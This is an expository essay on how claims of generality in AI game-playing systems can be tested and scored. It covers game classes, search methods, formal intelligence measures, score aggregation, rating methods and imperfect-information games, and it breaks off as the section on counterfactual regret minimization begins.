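# Testing claims of generality in AI systems with varied classes of games

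## What a claim of generality says and how games can test it

Researchers have tested artificial intelligence on games since the chess and draughts programs of the 1950s. For decades, almost every such program played only one game, and a small change to the rules of chess could make a chess program fail. This is narrow mastery, meaning strong play that depends on training or tuning for one game and disappears when the game changes. Many recent systems play dozens of games, and their developers often call them general, or "generalist". This is a generality claim, a statement that a system performs well across a range of tasks, including tasks it was not built or trained for.

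*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) makes a typical claim of generality. NitroGen is a neural network that turns the picture on the screen into gamepad actions. Its developers trained it on 40,000 hours of gameplay video from more than 1,000 games, and they write that it "transfers effectively to unseen games". A reader could take this to mean more than the experiment tested, namely that anyone can switch NitroGen on in a new game and it will play well.

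The claim that an AI system "plays many games" can mean at least four things, each stronger than the one before. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions and gives examples of each.

- One method, retrained for each game. Only the learning procedure carries over. DreamerV3 uses a single training configuration for more than 150 tasks, but it learns a separate model and a separate player for each of them.
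- One trained system that plays many games from its training. Gato, for instance, used one set of learned weights for Atari games, robotics and language.
- The same system playing an unseen game from its rules. Someone hands over the rules, in a formal language or in English, and the system has to play.
- The same system playing an unseen game whose rules it must discover. A system called Twin writes a program as a guess at how the game works, checks the guess against what has happened so far, and plans inside it.

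The order depends on how much the developers prepare for each game, not on how well the system plays. *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (Sacré, 2025) explains that programs in the research area called general game playing read the rules of a new game at run time. A program can do that and still play badly. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, plays far better than any human but trains from scratch for each game. It is easy to overstate a result by combining the breadth of one kind of claim with the level of play from another.

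For each of two games, Magne and colleagues trained the NitroGen network on everything except that game, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a limited amount of data from that game. They compared it with an identical network trained from scratch with the same data and computing budget. The pre-trained network completed on average 10% more tasks in one game and 25% more in the other, in relative terms. The largest gain, 52%, was in combat in a 3D action game with 30 hours of data. Navigation in that game gained 25%, and tasks built on mechanics peculiar to it gained 5%. Pre-training therefore gives NitroGen a head start on a new game, which is large where the game resembles many others and very small where it does not. This finding is useful, but it does not show that NitroGen can play an unseen game, because the network was fine-tuned on each game before it was tested.

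Other teams do test without retraining. *Lumine* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent trained on Genshin Impact completed the five-hour first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail with no further tuning. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes a successor trained on 134 games. It finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours, and also finished the story of the game's expansion, which was not in the training data.

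These tests use held-out material, meaning games or parts of games that the developers keep out of training. How much such a test proves depends on how much the held-out material differs from the training material. An expansion differs little from its parent game, since it keeps the controls and most of the rules. Honkai: Star Rail differs more from Genshin Impact because its combat is turn-based, though the same company made both. Even small differences can matter. Luo and colleagues cite experiments on Atari games in which a trained AI player failed when only the game's mode changed.

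These developers hope to find transfer, which is better performance on a new game because of what the system learned, or its developers built, for other games. Luo and colleagues describe a controlled study of transfer with 120 training configurations, in which more varied training worlds improved play in related worlds but helped little in distant ones.

### Games as trees, and the features that divide them

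We need a definition of a game before we can say how far apart two games are. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which presents a free library of games for research, uses the standard definition from game theory, the extensive form. In this form, a game has a finite set of players, plus a special player called chance, which moves at random with fixed probabilities, as when a die is rolled or a deck is shuffled. A history is the sequence of moves from the start to some point. The histories form a tree, with the opening position at the root and a branch for every legal move. At the end of each complete history z, every player i receives a numerical payoff uᵢ(z).

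The definition also groups histories into states, each containing all the histories that the player about to move cannot tell apart. In chess each state contains one history, because both players have seen every move. In poker a state contains one history for every hand the opponent might hold. A game has perfect information if every state contains a single history, and imperfect information otherwise.

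The payoffs determine whether the players' interests are opposed. If the payoffs add up to zero at every ending, the game is zero-sum and one player's gain is another's loss. If all players receive the same payoff at every ending, their interests coincide. All other games are general-sum, and the players' interests partly align and partly conflict.

Simultaneous moves are a form of hidden information. Lanctot and colleagues point out that in rock-paper-scissors, the first player could write a choice on paper and lay it face down before the second player chooses, and the game would be essentially the same.

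A game's length and input format also matter in practice. In a long game, it is harder to work out which move led to the win. The input may be symbols, such as a list of pieces and squares, or pixels, from which the system must identify the board before it can reason about it.

A game class is a set of games that share a feature of this kind. The OpenSpiel library includes all five games in the table.

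| Game | Hidden information | Chance | Players | Interests | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | none | none | 2 | opposed | at most 9 moves |
| Backgammon | none | dice | 2 | opposed | dozens of moves |
| Leduc poker (a six-card deck) | the opponent's card | the deal | 2 | opposed | two rounds of betting |
| Hanabi | one's own cards | the deal | 2 to 5 | shared | dozens of moves |
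| Bargaining over a set of items | what the items are worth to the other side | the draw of items and values | 2 | partly opposed | a few offers |

Hanabi is unusual among these games because each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The players win or lose as a team, relying on the few hints the rules allow.

Classifying games only by hidden information (yes or no), chance (yes or no) and interests (opposed, shared or mixed) gives twelve classes. Chess, Go and tic-tac-toe are all in the same class, so a system could master a hundred board games of that type and have no results in the other eleven. The five games in the table are more varied, but in all of them players take turns and a program normally receives the position as symbols, so success on all five would leave simultaneous moves and screen-reading untested. Deciding which games to draw, and with what probability, means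 choosing a task distribution, and formal measures of generality differ mainly in how that distribution is chosen.

### Three ways to build a player

Monte Carlo tree search picks a move by simulating many continuations and tallying how they end. It is common in general game playing, according to *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022), and it spends most of its effort on the parts of the tree that look promising so far. The program repeats four steps until time runs out.

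The first is to select. Starting from the current position, the program walks down the part of the tree it has already built, taking the move with the highest score each time. *AlphaViT* (2024), on a player for several board games and board sizes, gives this formula for the score (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero):

q/n + C × √(2 ln(N + 1) / n)

Here n is the number of times the search has tried the move, q is the sum of the results, and N is the number of visits to the position before the move. The first term is the move's average result. The second is a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried, and C (0.5 in that work) sets its size. Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried one move 60 times with an average result of 0.5, and another 5 times with an average of 0.2. Their scores are about 0.70 and 0.88, so the program tries the second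 move again despite its lower average, because five tries are not enough to dismiss it.

Next the program expands the tree by adding a new position at its edge. Then it simulates the rest of the game from that position. In the simplest version, it plays random moves to the end. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) notes that a trained neural network can estimate the result instead. Finally the program backs up the result by adding a win, a loss or a draw to the totals of every position along the path.

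The procedure suits many games because it contains no knowledge of chess or Go. It does need a simulator that can compute the result of a move. Stated rules provide one. When the rules aren't stated, the system has to build the simulator itself, as Twin does. Hidden information causes a different problem. The program can't determine which history it is in, so it has no single position to start from.

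In self-play, a system trains by playing against copies of itself and learning from the results. In AlphaZero, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and tree search uses both to find better moves than the network would find alone. Training then adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search preferred and the results that followed, which makes the next search stronger. This loop requires no human games, but it requires the rules and an enormous amount of play, separately for each game. Self-play also prepares a system mainly for players like itself, so in a cooperative game such as Hanabi it can produce signals that only another copy would understand.

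A language model can be tested on a game without being trained for it. Software describes the position in text, passes the model's reply to the game and checks that the move is legal. This software is part of the harness, which is everything around the model during a test: prompts, memory, tools and the way moves reach the game. Google runs a public competition of this type, Kaggle Game Arena. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced the competition in August 2025, acknowledged that the chess engine Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat every leading language model of the day.

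The harness can decide the result. Luo and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol, a large general model, with a much smaller model trained on gameplay, using four game benchmarks. When the game paused while the models computed, the large model led by about 52 points to 34. When the same models played without pauses, the small one led by 29.5 to 17.6. In another of their examples, a library of ready-made skills nearly tripled a system's progress in the dungeon game NetHack compared with basic actions, so part of the ability measured in such a case belongs to whoever wrote the library.

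Language models also raise the problem of contamination, the presence of test games or close copies of them in the training data. Training data drawn from much of the internet includes the rules of chess, its openings and many recorded games, so a model's good play in the opening may be recall. Live play against an opponent reduces the problem, since most games soon depart from the recorded ones, but the model can still draw on chess advice in its training data. A newly invented game gives much better evidence of generality.

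### Why researchers use games, and the standing objection

Games are practical tests because they have a winner or a score, so nobody has to judge whether an answer was good. Stronger opponents make the test harder, so the difficulty adjusts itself. Games are also easy to repeat. Sacré calls them "fast, cheap, and controlled environments", and Google plays more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. The number of games matters because even a run of 100 games between two equally strong players who never draw will quite often end 55 to 45.

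The standing objection is that success in games may not predict success elsewhere. Google asserts that a player who plans and adapts under pressure is thinking much as people do when they work on hard problems in science or business, but its announcement offers no evidence for this. The analogy is imperfect because a game has fixed rules, a known goal and a quick result, and a research project or a company often has none of these. If training on games helps only a little in very different games, there is little reason to expect it to help in a laboratory.

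The objection is strongest against systems that learned from games. A language model acquired its abilities mostly from other material, so a game tests a sample of those abilities, much as an exam question does. Only results from outside games can show whether performance on that sample predicts performance elsewhere. Failures are easier to interpret than successes, because a supposedly general system that cannot play a simple new game after reading the rules has a gap in its abilities, even if it does well at other tasks.

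### What a complete claim contains

A generality claim that someone else could check has this form: *this system, run through this harness, plays games drawn from this distribution at this level, compared with this player, given this much time and practice.*

Published claims often leave out the last part, the budget. In *Game-TARS*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested their agent on unseen browser games, running it at least five times on each and reporting the best of five. They disclose this and tested the rival model GPT-5 the same way. But an agent that succeeds in 30% of single attempts will succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time, so a reader who sees only the result will think the agent is much more reliable than it is.

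Luo and colleagues describe a Minecraft result that comes close to the full form. Four Gemini 4 Argon agents, starting from a random world on Easy difficulty, defeated the game's final boss in about 27 hours. They controlled their characters through a programming library instead of a keyboard and mouse, and they did this in a single run. A reader who wasn't told about the library and the single run would assume that the agents can see the game, steer their characters and win again.

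NitroGen's claim, filled in the same way, is much narrower than the original. The network reads one frame at a time and produces gamepad actions, while the harness pauses the game between decisions. After fine-tuning on 30 hours of a 3D action game held out of pre-training, it completes combat tasks 52% more often than an identical network trained only on those 30 hours.

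## Theory: which games to draw and how to combine the scores

Testing a claim of generality requires deciding which games to draw and how to combine many scores into one statement about a system's level. Either decision can change which of two systems ranks higher. The best-known attempt to settle the first includes every game that a computer could run.

### Every computable game, weighted by simplicity

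Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then make each part of that definition exact. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with new observations and a reward, which is a number the agent tries to make as large as possible. Games fit this scheme easily, since the position is the observation, a move is an action and a win brings the reward. Legg and Hutter admit every environment that a computer program can describe, provided the total reward never exceeds 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then:

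Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all these environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a game whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts 1/1024 as much.

The weights must be unequal, because infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to a finite number. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation of the data. For example, almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. When simple environments carry more weight, agents that prefer simple explanations will score higher on average.

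By this measure, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, has very low intelligence, which is the right result for a system that mastered only one game. Chess takes many bits to describe, so it adds little to the sum, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing on anything else. A crude program that keeps a table of which action led to reward after each observation ranks higher, because it picks up simple regularities in nearly every environment.

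Nobody can compute the score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) estimate it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates approach the true value but nobody knows how close they are. The weights also depend on the programming language in which the descriptions are written. Changing the language changes their lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, but each bit changes a weight by a factor of two, so Legg and Hutter concede that the change can alter how agents rank.

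*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but makes a more basic objection, rejecting Occam's razor as the justification for the weights. If that is right, the formula uses just one of many possible distributions, and it is an open question whether a test could do without any such preference.

### No free lunch

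A very small game shows why it could not. A player chooses between two buttons, left and right, in each of three rounds. One button scores a point each round, and the player sees which one it was after choosing. There are eight possible sequences of scoring buttons, and so eight games. One player starts with left and then always chooses the button that scored in the previous round. Another starts with left and then always chooses the button that did not score in the previous round.

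If all eight games are equally likely, every player averages exactly 1.5 points, including these two, because after any history, the left button earns the next point in half of the games consistent with it and the right button does in the other half. If instead the two games in which the same button always earns the point make up 80% of the distribution, and the other six share the rest equally, the repeating player averages 2.23 points and the switching player 0.77.

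In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods have the same average performance over all possible problems, weighted equally, a result they called "no free lunch". So no system is better than another at games in general, if that means every conceivable game counted equally.

The usual reply is that the average doesn't matter, since the world has regularities and most of those conceivable games have none. That is correct, and anyone who expects certain regularities has chosen a distribution over games, whether or not they write it down. Every claim of generality should therefore include the distribution. Under the theorem, a system can still be general, but only over a stated range of games with stated weights.

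### Games that a person would play

In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) turn universal intelligence into a test that someone could run. They restrict the environments to games written in a game description language, a formal language for rules. A game's complexity is the length of its description plus the logarithm of the computing time it needs. With base-2 logarithms, doubling the computing time adds as much complexity as one more bit of description. The tester draws games at random, favoring simple ones, and averages the results, which gives a better estimate the longer the test runs.

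The player has a fixed time budget and may spend part of it practising. It decides when practice ends and can't go back, and only its scores after that point count. If the test measured improvement instead, a system could cheat by playing badly on purpose at first.

In this scheme, each game's weight depends largely on the description language. Schaul and colleagues mention that tic-tac-toe takes two pages in the language of Stanford's general game playing competition and six lines in Ludi, a language for board games. The game would therefore have a tiny weight in a test that used the first language and a much larger weight in one that used the second.

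Schaul and colleagues respond to the complaint that most random games are meaningless by arguing that games nobody can win, and games everybody wins, do not change how the systems rank. That is true, but if 95 of 100 drawn games are like this, the ranking depends on only five.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, want to draw from all the games that people could design for other people, weighting each by how likely people are to create it and pass it on. Their platform samples a small part of that range. They object to universal distributions because most of the weight falls on games that no one would build or enjoy. They argue that people invent games partly to practise for life, and that human games taken together therefore cover the skills that life requires.

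The same player can score differently under the two distributions. Legg and Hutter admitted that they did not know how well a person would do on their measure, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. People do well on human games almost by definition. The human distribution seems the better choice for most public claims, because readers who hear a system called "general" will think of the things people do. But no formula defines this distribution, so two testers can't check that they drew from the same one. Contamination is also more likely than with games a computer generates at random, because people write about human games.

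### Measuring how a system came to play well

A developer who knew the distribution could prepare a system for every game in it, and the system would score well on any of these tests. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet therefore proposes judging a system by how little it needed in order to learn. He separates the learning system from the player it produces, and calls only the learning system intelligent, however skilled the player is. In AlphaZero's case, the training procedure is the learning system and the finished chess network is the player.

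For each game, the learning system earns:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet averages this over the possible courses of training and over all the games in a chosen scope. The value is how much the tester cares about the game. The last three quantities are all fractions of the length of the shortest program that plays the game well enough.

- Priors are the part of that program which the learning system already contains at the start.
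- Experience is the part that training supplies. Only relevant information that is new to the learner counts, so repetition adds nothing.
- Generalisation difficulty is the part still missing for someone who has the learning system's starting state and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training.

Suppose the shortest good program has 1,000 bits, and two systems produce players of equal strength. The first system starts with 200 of those bits, gains 300 in training, and faces a generalisation difficulty of 500 bits, so its ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second has 800 bits built in by its developers, gains 100 in training, and faces a generalisation difficulty of 100 bits. Its ratio is 0.1 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.11, which is a ninth of the first system's ratio.

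Chollet's measure captures something that plain scores miss, but it still requires choosing a distribution. He acknowledges that it holds only for a chosen scope of tasks and chosen values. It also relies on shortest programs, which nobody can compute in general, and he offers it as a guide for designing tests.

The definition also has a problem with games whose rules are known, because it puts no limit on running time. A short program that searches the whole tree of chess counts as a perfect solution, even though the search could never finish in practice. A system given the rules and a search routine therefore starts with nearly the entire solution, and would score close to zero however well it learned to play at normal speed. Chollet acknowledges that he left computing time out and suggests that others could add it.

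Tests built on Chollet's definition have to use specific tasks, and his ARC-AGI benchmarks began with abstract visual puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may end up measuring aptitude for that class of puzzle.

### Separating breadth from strength

So far one number has stood for both how well a system plays and how widely. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, split it in two. They give every task a difficulty h and plot the system's success rate, ψ(h), against it. The area under the curve is the system's capability, Ψ. Generality depends on how close the curve comes to a single step, with success at everything up to some difficulty and failure beyond it. To measure this they compute the spread:

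S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M is the integral of h × ψ(h)

Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with equally many tasks at every level, and three systems each solve half of all tasks. They have the same average score and the same capability of 5, but their generality differs. The first solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing above, so its spread is 0 and its generality is infinite. The second solves half the tasks at every level and has a spread of 5. The third solves only the tasks above difficulty 5 and has a spread of about 7.1.

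In practice, high capability does not always come with high generality. On puzzles that ask for the next letter in a series, two simple programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but less generality than most of the 48 people tested. The programs solved hard series of one kind and missed easy ones of another. In results from 23 AI systems on 45 Atari games, capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (between −0.17 and −0.01, depending on the method).

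Generality results depend on how difficulty is measured. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that classify flowers, switching to a different measure of difficulty changed the correlation between capability and generality from −0.32 to 0.11. For the Atari games they had no independent measure, so they derived difficulty from the systems' own results. An easy game is then one that most systems do well on, and a system with unusual strengths looks less general than one that fails where the others fail.

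The word "generality" can also mislead, because the metric measures consistency across whatever tasks the tester supplies. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found positive average generality at two world championships for chess computers, although every entrant was playing chess. The tester still has to supply a broad range of tasks.

### Four games and several averages

Most published results give scores on a list of games and some kind of average, instead of using any of these measures. Suppose two systems play four games, with typical human play set at 100 in each. System A scores 400, 100, 0 and 0, and System B scores 60 on all four.

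| Way of combining the scores | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 125 | 60 |
| Median | 50 | 60 |
| Interquartile mean | 50 | 60 |
| Geometric mean, zeros raised to 1 | 14.1 | 60 |
| Geometric mean, zeros raised to 0.1 | 4.5 | 60 |
| Games at human level or above | 2 | 0 |

A's developers could truthfully say their system is "25% better than humans on average". B's developers could reply that theirs is either four or thirteen times as good as A, depending on a detail in a footnote.

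In an arithmetic mean, one very high score can offset two complete failures, so the mean is a poor basis for a claim of breadth. The median does not depend on how large the 400 is, but it also would not change if B's score in its worst game fell from 60 to 0.

An interquartile mean drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. With four games, it equals the median. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, use it to keep a few extreme scores from dominating the average. This makes sense when those scores are noise, but a claim of generality is partly about the worst games. A system that scores 100 on 75 games and 0 on the other 25 has an interquartile mean of 100.

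The geometric mean multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. Testers avoid this by raising low scores to a floor. Ying and colleagues use a floor of 1 and a ceiling of 10,000, with the human median at 100. The floor has no natural value, but it can change the result considerably. In this example, A gets 14.1 with a floor of 1 and 4.5 with a floor of 0.1. With the floor at 1, doubling A's best score to 800 lifts its result only to 16.8, while raising both zeros to 10 lifts it to 44.7. The geometric mean therefore suits a claim about breadth, as long as the tester fixes the floor in advance and shows how changing it affects the results.

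No ordinary average corrects for a list that overrepresents one kind of game. Adding four close copies of A's best game raises A's median from 50 to 400, while B's stays at 60. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) introduces Nash averaging to prevent this. The method is based on a contest in which one player picks a system, an opponent picks a game, and the first player receives the system's score. At equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy, the opponent's probabilities of picking each game become the games' weights. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. Copies of a game share its weight. For A and B, the opponent picks the game in which A scores 400 so rarely that A's expected score falls to 60, the same as B's.

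The same method changed the result on Atari, where Balduzzi and colleagues found that human play tied with the best agents of the time. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the method may put all the weight on just a few tasks, and that testers can't give more weight to the games they consider more important.

### How much a perfect score proves

A list of games is also a sample, and a system can pass every game in a small sample while still failing some of the games in the wider distribution. Suppose a system solves all 50 games drawn independently from the stated distribution. A system that fails 5.8% of games would do the same about one time in twenty, so at the usual 95% confidence, the perfect score rules out only failure rates above about 6%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes 299 games without a failure.

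Playing each game many times does not help with this, because a thousand matches of chess give a precise score for chess but no information about the next game drawn. For system A in the example above, the standard error of the arithmetic mean is about 95 points because its scores differ so much between games. Its 65-point lead over B could easily disappear with four other games. Testing both systems on the same games, as Schaul and colleagues recommend, at least prevents one system from drawing easier games by luck.

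The calculation also assumes independent draws. Fifty levels of one puzzle, or fifty games that one program generated from a single template, may amount to only a few independent games. An overall failure rate can also hide failure on a whole class of games. If games with hidden information make up 2% of the distribution, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. The system could then fail every such game and keep its perfect score. A tester can avoid this by drawing a fixed number of games from each class and reporting the results for each class separately.

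### Ratings when results go in a circle

Many games have no score that means anything alone, only wins and losses against other players. The usual tool is Elo, which the chess world uses. It gives each player a rating r, and the predicted chance that player i beats player j is:

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

An Elo lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) points out that Elo was designed for chess and doesn't use information about tasks. Pooling results from several games can therefore make its ratings unreliable.

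The results of three systems, X, Y and Z, on three games may not fit any set of ratings. For example, the better system at each game might always win, with the order X, Y, Z in the first game, Y, Z, X in the second, and Z, X, Y in the third. Over all three games, X then beats Y two times in three, Y beats Z two times in three, and Z beats X two times in three. On the Elo scale, a two-thirds win rate corresponds to a lead of 120 points, so X should be 120 points above Y, and Y 120 above Z. That would put X 240 points above Z, with an 80% chance of winning, but X beats Z only a third of the time. If all pairs play equally often, the closest fit gives the three systems the same rating and predicts 50% for every pairing, which is wrong for all of them. If X plays Y often and Z rarely, X gets the highest rating only because of the schedule.

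*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) borrows a method from evolutionary biology that can represent cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. It starts from a table with the win rate of every pair of systems. It then simulates a population in which everyone uses the same system, say X. Occasionally one member switches to a different system, and the chance that this system takes over the population depends on how it does against X. These chances define a random process that moves from system to system. A system's score is the share of time the population spends using it in the long run.

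In the example, Z replaces X, Y replaces Z, X replaces Y, and each gets a third of the time. A fourth system that lost to all of them would get almost none. The number of matches between two systems has no direct effect, because each pair has one entry in the table. A parameter, α, sets how strongly a better win rate helps a newcomer replace the current system, and Omidshafiei and colleagues advise raising it until the ranking stops changing. At very high α, however, winning 51% of matches counts the same as winning 99%.

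Soft Condorcet Optimization treats each game as a voter who ranks the systems. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) shows where this differs from Elo with an example of five votes. Suppose the order is X, Y, Z in two games and Z, X, Y in the other three. Z beats X in three of the five games and also beats Y in three, so Z is the Condorcet winner, the candidate who wins every one-to-one comparison. But Elo puts X first, because X always beats Y and so wins seven comparisons in total, while Z wins six.

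The method gives every system a rating θ and goes through every pair of systems in every vote. If a voter ranked a above b, it adds a penalty of 1 / (1 + e^((θₐ − θ_b)/τ)), which is close to 0 when a's rating is much higher than b's and close to 1 when it is much lower. The parameter τ sets how sharply the penalty changes between these values. A program then adjusts the ratings to minimize the total penalty. Lanctot and colleagues proved that a Condorcet winner always has the highest possible rating at the true minimum. The usual search procedure may miss that minimum, but in their tests with up to 500 candidates it ranked the Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of cases.

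In practice, Soft Condorcet Optimization improves modestly on Elo. On records of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, its ranking put the wrong player first in an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs in each unseen game, compared with 8.34 for Elo and 10.5 for guessing. It did better than competing methods in simulated tournaments where most pairs had never met, a common situation when new models appear every month.

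It isn't obvious that Z deserves first place for generality, because it comes last in two of the five games, while X is never worse than second. Voting also can't settle the order when the games' preferences form a perfect circle, because three different orders then fit equally well. Li and colleagues combine the two methods, using AlphaRank to compare search programs within each game and then Soft Condorcet Optimization with each game as a voter. But ten similar board games will still outvote one poker game. Ratings are also relative to the other systems tested, so one system will come first even if they all play badly.

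### Does a common factor prove generality?

Another argument for generality starts from correlations. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on some mental tests usually did well on others. Factor analysis, which grew out of this observation, looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain such correlations. If a single factor accounts for most of the differences between AI models across many games, that factor may seem to be general ability and to prove that the models are general.

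The conclusion doesn't follow, because correlations show whether the models keep the same order from game to game, not how well any of them plays. Suppose human level is 100, and five models score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on board games and 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on poker. The correlation is perfect and one factor explains all the variation, yet no model exceeds a tenth of human level at poker. A game that every model fails completely drops out of the analysis because the scores don't differ. The common factor may also have a mundane cause, such as newer models having more computing power and more data of every kind.

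Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that such a factor describes a population. A few very specialised systems can belong to a population with a strong common factor. Conversely, when 496 people solved maze puzzles, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation, but some individuals were very general by the spread measure. A common factor is still useful for prediction, since a model that leads on the tested games will probably lead on similar ones. Finding out whether it can play a game of another class requires testing it on that class.

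## Hidden information: why strength in one class of games does not vouch for another

AlphaZero mastered chess and Go but could not play poker, and more training would not have helped. Li and colleagues point out that its kind of tree search works very well in games with perfect information but cannot produce a hard-to-beat strategy for poker. Methods that can produce one usually scale badly to games with many possible moves or players. Even a game in which each player moves only once is enough to show why poker needs a different method.

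### A game that ordinary search cannot solve

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The table shows a player's payoff, with that player's choice on the left and the opponent's along the top.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
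|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

Anyone who always makes the same choice will lose to an opponent who knows it, so at equilibrium both players must mix their choices. A player will only mix choices that are equally good, because otherwise it would pay to drop the worse ones. Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. The three choices then earn, on average:

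- rock: −p + 2s
- paper: r − 2s
- scissors: 2p − 2r

The game is the same for both players, so neither can expect to win at equilibrium, and all three amounts must be zero. The first gives p = 2s and the second gives r = 2s. Since the probabilities add up to 1, 5s = 1. Equilibrium play is therefore 0.4 rock, 0.4 paper and 0.2 scissors.

Brown and colleagues write the game as a sequence in which the first player chooses and the second then chooses without seeing the first choice. A chess program searching this game would value the position after each first move and pick the best. Against equilibrium play, all three positions are worth exactly 0, so the program cannot derive the equilibrium probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 from these values. It could play rock every time, and an opponent who noticed would play paper. If the program instead assumes that the second player can see the first choice,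 rock loses 1 and the other two moves lose 2, so it still always plays rock.

The search fails because these positions have no fixed value. Rock is worth 0 to someone who plays it 40% of the time, and −1 to someone who always plays it against an opponent who knows this. A chess position is equally good however the players reached it, and AlphaZero's search relies on that. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues explain in *DeepStack* (2017) that the value of a poker position depends on how both players would have acted earlier with every hand they might hold.

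### Guessing the hidden cards

A natural fix is to deal the unseen cards at random, solve the resulting open game, repeat this many times and average the results. Programs for bridge and solitaire have used this method. *Combining Prediction of Human Decisions with ISMCTS in Imperfect Information Games* (2017) explains why the method does not converge to an equilibrium. A frequently reported problem is strategy fusion, in which the program samples the hidden cards and then plays as if it knew them.

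Suppose a coin lies under a cup. A player can take 0.7 points now, or play on and guess the coin, earning 1 point for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. Guessing is worth 0.5 points on average, so the player should take the 0.7. Now suppose a program samples how the coin might lie and picks the best guess for each sample. It guesses heads in the half of its samples where the coin is heads, and tails in the other half. It scores 1 point in every sample, so it values playing on at 1 and turns down the 0.7. Taking more samples would not fix this, because the program lets the player choose differently in two situations that the player cannot tell apart.

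*Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) describes a second problem, non-locality, which means that the likely hidden cards depend on earlier moves. An opponent who has just raised probably doesn't hold a weak hand, so a program that treats every possible hand as equally likely overestimates the chance of a weak one.

Some versions of this search work better. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) delays the point at which the search treats hidden cards as known, which helps most in games where strategy fusion matters. Information set Monte Carlo tree search pools its statistics over all the situations a player can't tell apart. But in *Student of Games*, Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021) tested that method with many different settings on Leduc poker, where each player starts a hand by putting in one chip. Even the best setting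 lost 0.465 chips per hand to an opponent who knew its strategy.

### Exploitability

That figure is the method's exploitability, which is how much a strategy loses, compared with equilibrium play, against an opponent who knows it and responds optimally. For a strategy π in a game between two players with opposed interests:

exploitability(π) = v* − min u(π, σ)

Here u(π, σ) is the average payoff of π against an opposing strategy σ, the minimum is over all opposing strategies, and v* is the payoff that equilibrium play guarantees. If the two seats differ, researchers usually average over both.

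In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, v* is 0. The worst opponent for "always rock" is "always paper", which reduces the payoff to −1, so the exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1, the highest possible. A player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, because against "always paper" they lose 0.5 and win 0.25 per round on average. Playing each move a third of the time brings the exploitability to 0. The modified game changes only the scoring, but in it the same even mix has an exploitability of 1/3, because an opponent who always plays rock wins 2 points in a third of the rounds and loses 1 in another third.

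Match results can fail to show how exploitable a strategy is. "Always rock" beats anyone who favors scissors, and it ties on average with a perfect player of the ordinary game, because the even mix ties on average with every strategy. A long match against the best possible opponent would therefore not reveal that "always rock" is as exploitable as any strategy can be. Exploitability accounts for every possible opponent, including ones nobody has met yet. It does not measure how much a player wins from weak opponents. The perfect player only ties with "always rock", for example, when always playing paper would win a point per round.

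### Counterfactual regret minimization

Counterfactual regret minimization is the standard way to compute a strategy with low exploitability. A program plays both sides and repeats these steps:

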